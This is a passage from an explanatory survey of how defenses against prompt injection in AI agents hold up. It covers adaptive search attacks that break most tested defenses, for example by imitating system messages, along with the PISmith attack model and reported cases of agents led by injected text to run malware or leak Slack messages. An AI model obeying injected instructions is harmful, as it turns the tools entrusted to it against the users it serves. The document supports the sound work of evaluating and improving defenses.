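| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: every case tested. MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| A check the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON: 95% (76% without information about it). Data Sentinel: over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

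Results differed most from earlier figures for defenses trained on attacks. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of injections, but an automated search raised it to 96%. Its designers had trained it on many injections, hoping it would learn to ignore any instructions in untrusted text. The attackers got through by imitating system messages, a weakness Nasr and colleagues found in most of their attempts against such defenses.

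These percentages don't show how much each defense contributed, because some models resist attacks better than others even without one. Nasr and colleagues ran the same search on undefended models, using 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The table gives attack success rates, and in the last column the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, all in percent:

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
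|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search got past PIGuard 71% of the time and MELON 89% of the time. PIGuard stopped 29% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work may lose even this advantage when its operators set a threshold their users can accept.

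The results on GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided than the study's summary. Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor each cut the search's success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would close the gap. This is plausible, because they ran the search only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs, but they didn't demonstrate it. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini, so its effect on GPT-5 Mini may not carry over to other models.

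The contest for human attackers offered $20,000 in prizes. As a group, the entrants broke all 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The group may therefore have done better than the search mainly because its members started from different ideas.

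The contest also recorded the share of submissions that succeeded with and without each defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The organizers paid for the shortest successful prompt, so anyone who found one that worked had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it, which raises the share. The higher share with PromptGuard therefore doesn't show that it helped the attackers. Whether anyone broke the defense is a better measure here than the share of submissions that did.

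### Replies and defenses that have held

Defense designers have seldom disputed these results. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all 13 image defenses before submitting their paper. All but one team replied, and every team that did accepted that the attacks worked.

Some designers respond with a new defense. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes people who worked on MetaSecAlign, reports that MetaSecAlign does badly against PISmith, an attack that trains a separate language model to break each target. When applied to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, MetaSecAlign cut the success rate of a simple adaptive attack from 99.0% to 5.5%, but PISmith still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 97.9% with no defense.

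Peng and colleagues think the problem is that MetaSecAlign learns from pairs of complete replies, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection, so it gets no signal about which words in a mixed reply were wrong. In SecOPD, the model answers a request that contains an injection. The original model then rates each token by how likely it would have been to write it without the injection. Training reinforces tokens that fit the user's task and discourages those that follow the injection. PISmith's success rate against SecOPD was 9.0%.

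This is a large improvement, but it comes from the designers' own test. They counted an attack as successful only if two language models, each asked three times, both judged it successful all three times, which may leave out some real successes. They also ran PISmith themselves, so nobody outside the team had yet tried to find an attack suited to SecOPD.

Peng and colleagues also report that SecOPD resisted attacks on agents that use tools, a setting absent from its training. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against MetaSecAlign, a difference of about eight of 949 cases. The attack was also fixed, and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks in AgentDojo before the search in "The Attacker Moves Second" broke it. SecOPD's result is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts.

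A few defenses have survived outside testing. Of the nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, two did not rely on misleading gradients, and both used forms of adversarial training. The better known of the two classified 47% of images correctly under the paper's attacks, which could change each pixel only up to a stated limit. This result did not contradict what its designers had claimed. The defense held up partly because they had claimed a modest result against one precisely described attacker. Its protection against other kinds of image change is limited.

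For agents, the most promising candidates act outside the model. Progent checks each action an agent attempts against rules about what the agent may do, so an injection may fail to cause harm even if the model follows it. Its designers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In an independent test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* found that it cut the rate from 25.8% to 4.2% on a different model, and that an attack designed to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

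The researchers call this a single small data point, because they used a weak 7-billion-parameter model and one handwritten attack template. The adapted attack was also probably poorly adapted, since it succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary injections. Someone who knows the defense can always use the ordinary injections, so the attacker's true success rate was at least 4.2%.

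CaMeL, another defense of this type, tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. Its designers report that no injections succeeded within their threat model and that the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the defense. They also showed that an attacker could still extract information through side channels, which are indirect signals such as whether an action took place. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because it plans the agent's actions before reading untrusted text, so their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They also say that such defenses suit a limited range of tasks. The exclusion was partly justified, but it means CaMeL has not undergone the test that the other 12 defenses failed. Testing it would require scenarios in which the agent has to choose its actions based on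 what it reads.

### Which defenses get attacked

The studies differ in how they picked their targets, and this affects what their counts mean:

| Study | How the researchers chose the defenses | Tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Recent methods for detecting adversarial examples | 10 | 10 |
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | Defenses at one conference that claimed to resist full access, except those with proofs | 9 | 6, and 1 partly |
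| Tramèr and colleagues | One for each distinct idea, from three conferences | 13 | 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues | A practical selection of three types | 8 | 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues | A range of techniques, without those that plan in advance | 12 | 12, fully or substantially |

Adding the rows gives 50 broken defenses out of 52, but that isn't the share of all defenses that would fail. At least two defenses, Prompt Sandwiching and Protect AI's detector, appear in both studies of language models. Researchers also prefer targets that are well known or look breakable, and failed attacks are hard to publish. If a team attacks 20 defenses, breaks 15 and writes only about those, readers will see 15 out of 15.

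The ICLR study is the best guide to an overall rate because it set its inclusion rule first and then reported on every defense that met it, including the two that held. Tramèr and colleagues also fixed their list in advance and state that they didn't drop any defense because of its result. But they chose their 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the list isn't a random sample.

The same bias makes it hard to interpret a defense with no known breaks. The formula for a failed attack applies here if p is the chance that somebody seriously attacks a weak defense and breaks it. Suppose 90% of published defenses are weak, a serious attacker would break 90% of the weak ones, and only 20% of defenses ever face a serious attacker. Then p is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, and a defense without a published break still has an 88% chance of being weak. If every defense faced a serious attacker, that chance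 would be 47%. The lack of a published break counts in a defense's favor only if people have tried to break it, so researchers should publish their failed attempts too, with the hours and methods they used.

### Tests in time order

Researchers can also follow a defense without trying to break it, by freezing it on a set date, collecting the attacks people make afterward and scoring the defense against them each month. Antivirus testers run a version of this called a retrospective test. They stop updating a product on a chosen day and run it on malware that first appeared later, so it can't rely on stored descriptions of those programs. The result measures how well the product's general rules work on new malware, not how well it protects customers day to day, because customers normally receive frequent updates.

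Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much the order of the data matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and used them to test three published malware classifiers. They scored each by F₁, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall R (the share of malicious apps flagged):

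F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Pendlebury and colleagues tested two malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 to 2016. With the usual method, tenfold cross-validation, they mixed apps from all three years and tested on a random tenth at a time. DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid scored 0.83. When they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Random mixing almost guarantees that the training data includes a relative of every malicious app in the test set. Splitting the apps by date automatically withholds new families, in the proportions in which they appeared.

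They compared classifiers by the area under time, the average height of the curve that plots a score against the month. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months:

AUT(f, N) = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

A perfect classifier scores 1. Over 24 months, a third classifier, a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN, scored 0.64 and DREBIN scored 0.58, although cross-validation had suggested that they were about equal. DREBIN was better for the first few months, so the right choice depended on how long users would go without retraining the classifier.

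A defense's average score over time can hide a sharp drop. Suppose one defense catches 90% of attacks for six months and 10% for the next six, while another catches 50% throughout. Both average 50% over the year, an area under time of 0.50, but operators would want to replace the first after six months. Testers should publish the monthly scores alongside the average.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test, which carry over to AI safety defenses:

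- **Every training example must be older than every test example.** For a defense built on a language model, this includes the model's training data. A test on jailbreaks from 2023 isn't in time order if the model learned from text written in 2025.
- **Harmless and harmful examples must come from the same period.** Otherwise, a detector can learn to recognize the period. If the harmless chats date from 2023 and the attacks from 2026, any mention of a recent product becomes a sign of an attack.
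- **The test must contain a realistic share of attacks.** When nine tenths of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even in time order. When only a tenth of the test apps were malicious, the same classifiers scored 0.45 and 0.30.

A detector's F₁ score depends on how common attacks are, and in chat services they may be very rare. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages has an F₁ of 0.90 if one in ten messages is an attack, but 0.15 if one in a thousand is. Testers should therefore track the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, using the threshold set when the defense was frozen.

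Labels also need time to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped at 2016 partly because antivirus programs can take about a year to agree on whether an app is malicious. They also left out apps that only a few antivirus programs flagged, about 13% of their source collection. Leaving out doubtful cases gives cleaner labels but probably makes the test easier than real use.

For language models, the closest equivalent is the study by Piet and colleagues, in which a frozen jailbreak detector missed more attacks as the months passed. To counter this, they regularly retrained the detector on its own most confident predictions and added a separate monitor for attacks unlike any seen before. The monitor was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, so it works better as an addition than as a replacement. Retrained defenses still need testing because, according to *TESSERACT*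 (2024), an extended version of the malware study, even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Since a retrained defense has learned from attacks that appeared after the freeze, testers should score the frozen and retrained versions separately.

Tests in time order have small samples because few really new attack families appear in a year. If a defense stops all six that appear in six months, the 95% upper limit on the share of new families that get through is still 39%. The attackers may also have had no reason to evade this particular defense, especially if it exists only in a paper, so a good score shows only that it copes with ordinary change in what people try.

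### Failures noticed in use

All the evidence so far comes from people who went looking for failures. Once a defense is part of a product, failures can also happen without anyone staging them. They can involve an ordinary user who meant no harm, or parts of the system that no test included, such as the accounts and tools an agent can reach. Because nobody has to imagine these failures first, they can also reveal kinds of harm that testers hadn't thought to measure.

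Few such cases are known, because someone has to notice a failure, recognize its cause and make it public. Attackers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. Peng and colleagues mention a prompt injection that led Anthropic's web-browsing agent to download and run malware, and another that took private messages from Slack. Even these well-known failures in real products were reported by security researchers who were looking for them.

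Known failures are also a biased sample. People notice a deleted file more readily than slightly wrong advice, and they report failures in popular products more often. Developers who monitor their systems closely will find more problems, so a long list of incidents can reflect good monitoring. Since nobody knows how many attacks took place, the number of reports doesn't give a failure rate.

Searching a system's logs helps, but it finds only the attacks that the search method can pick up. Piet and colleagues took a collection of real conversations, read the 1,200 prompts that had produced toxic replies, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreaks whose replies didn't look toxic would have stayed in the collection as harmless examples. If a detector later flagged one of those, the test would count a correct detection as a false alarm.

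Comparing the failures found by two independent methods gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose users report 40 failures, a log review finds 30, and six appear on both lists. The review found six of the 40 that users reported, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all failures, there are about 30 / 0.15 = 200 in total. The two methods together have found 64, so about 136 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and recapturing animals. Conspicuous failures tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, and the estimate leaves out failures that neither method can detect.

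### What to publish and keep up to date

A paper's results stay the same while the attacks change, so readers need a separate record that the designers or an outside group maintain. At a minimum, it should include:

- **The code, and the model where possible.** All the designers of the 13 image defenses had released their code or supplied it on request, which made it possible for outsiders to check their claims. For language models, Nasr and colleagues also ask designers to provide an easy way for people to try attacks by hand.
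- **The exact version.** This covers the base model, the thresholds and any instructions, since a defense can do well on one model and fail on another. If the developer updates a hosted system, earlier results no longer describe it.
- **The date of the design freeze and of the last serious attack.** The entry for the last attack should state who made it, how much effort they spent and whether they knew the design. "No known breaks" means little if nobody has tried since publication.
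- **Every known break, including partial ones.** Each entry needs the attack family, the success rate, the number of attempts and the attacker's access. Where publishing the attack itself would help others misuse it, the record can describe it by type.
- **Repairs, and what testers ran afterward.** The entry should name the attack families behind each repair, since they no longer count as withheld.
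- **Attacks that failed.** These help readers judge how much an unbroken defense has been through.

For MetaSecAlign, the entries might look like this:

| Date | Who tested it | Model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Its designers | Llama 3.3 70B | Fixed injections from AgentDojo | 2% |
| October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Automated search on AgentDojo | 96% |
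| August 2026 | Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.6 27B | PISmith, on a different benchmark | 94.0% |

Someone who read only the first row could reasonably choose the defense for an agent that handles email. If they read all three, they would know that two attack methods had broken it on two models, and that some of the same researchers had since proposed a successor. The record should appear wherever people download the defense, because they may never see a later paper that breaks it. When a break invalidates the original claim, the designers should change the claim there too, instead of adding the new result at the bottom of a list.
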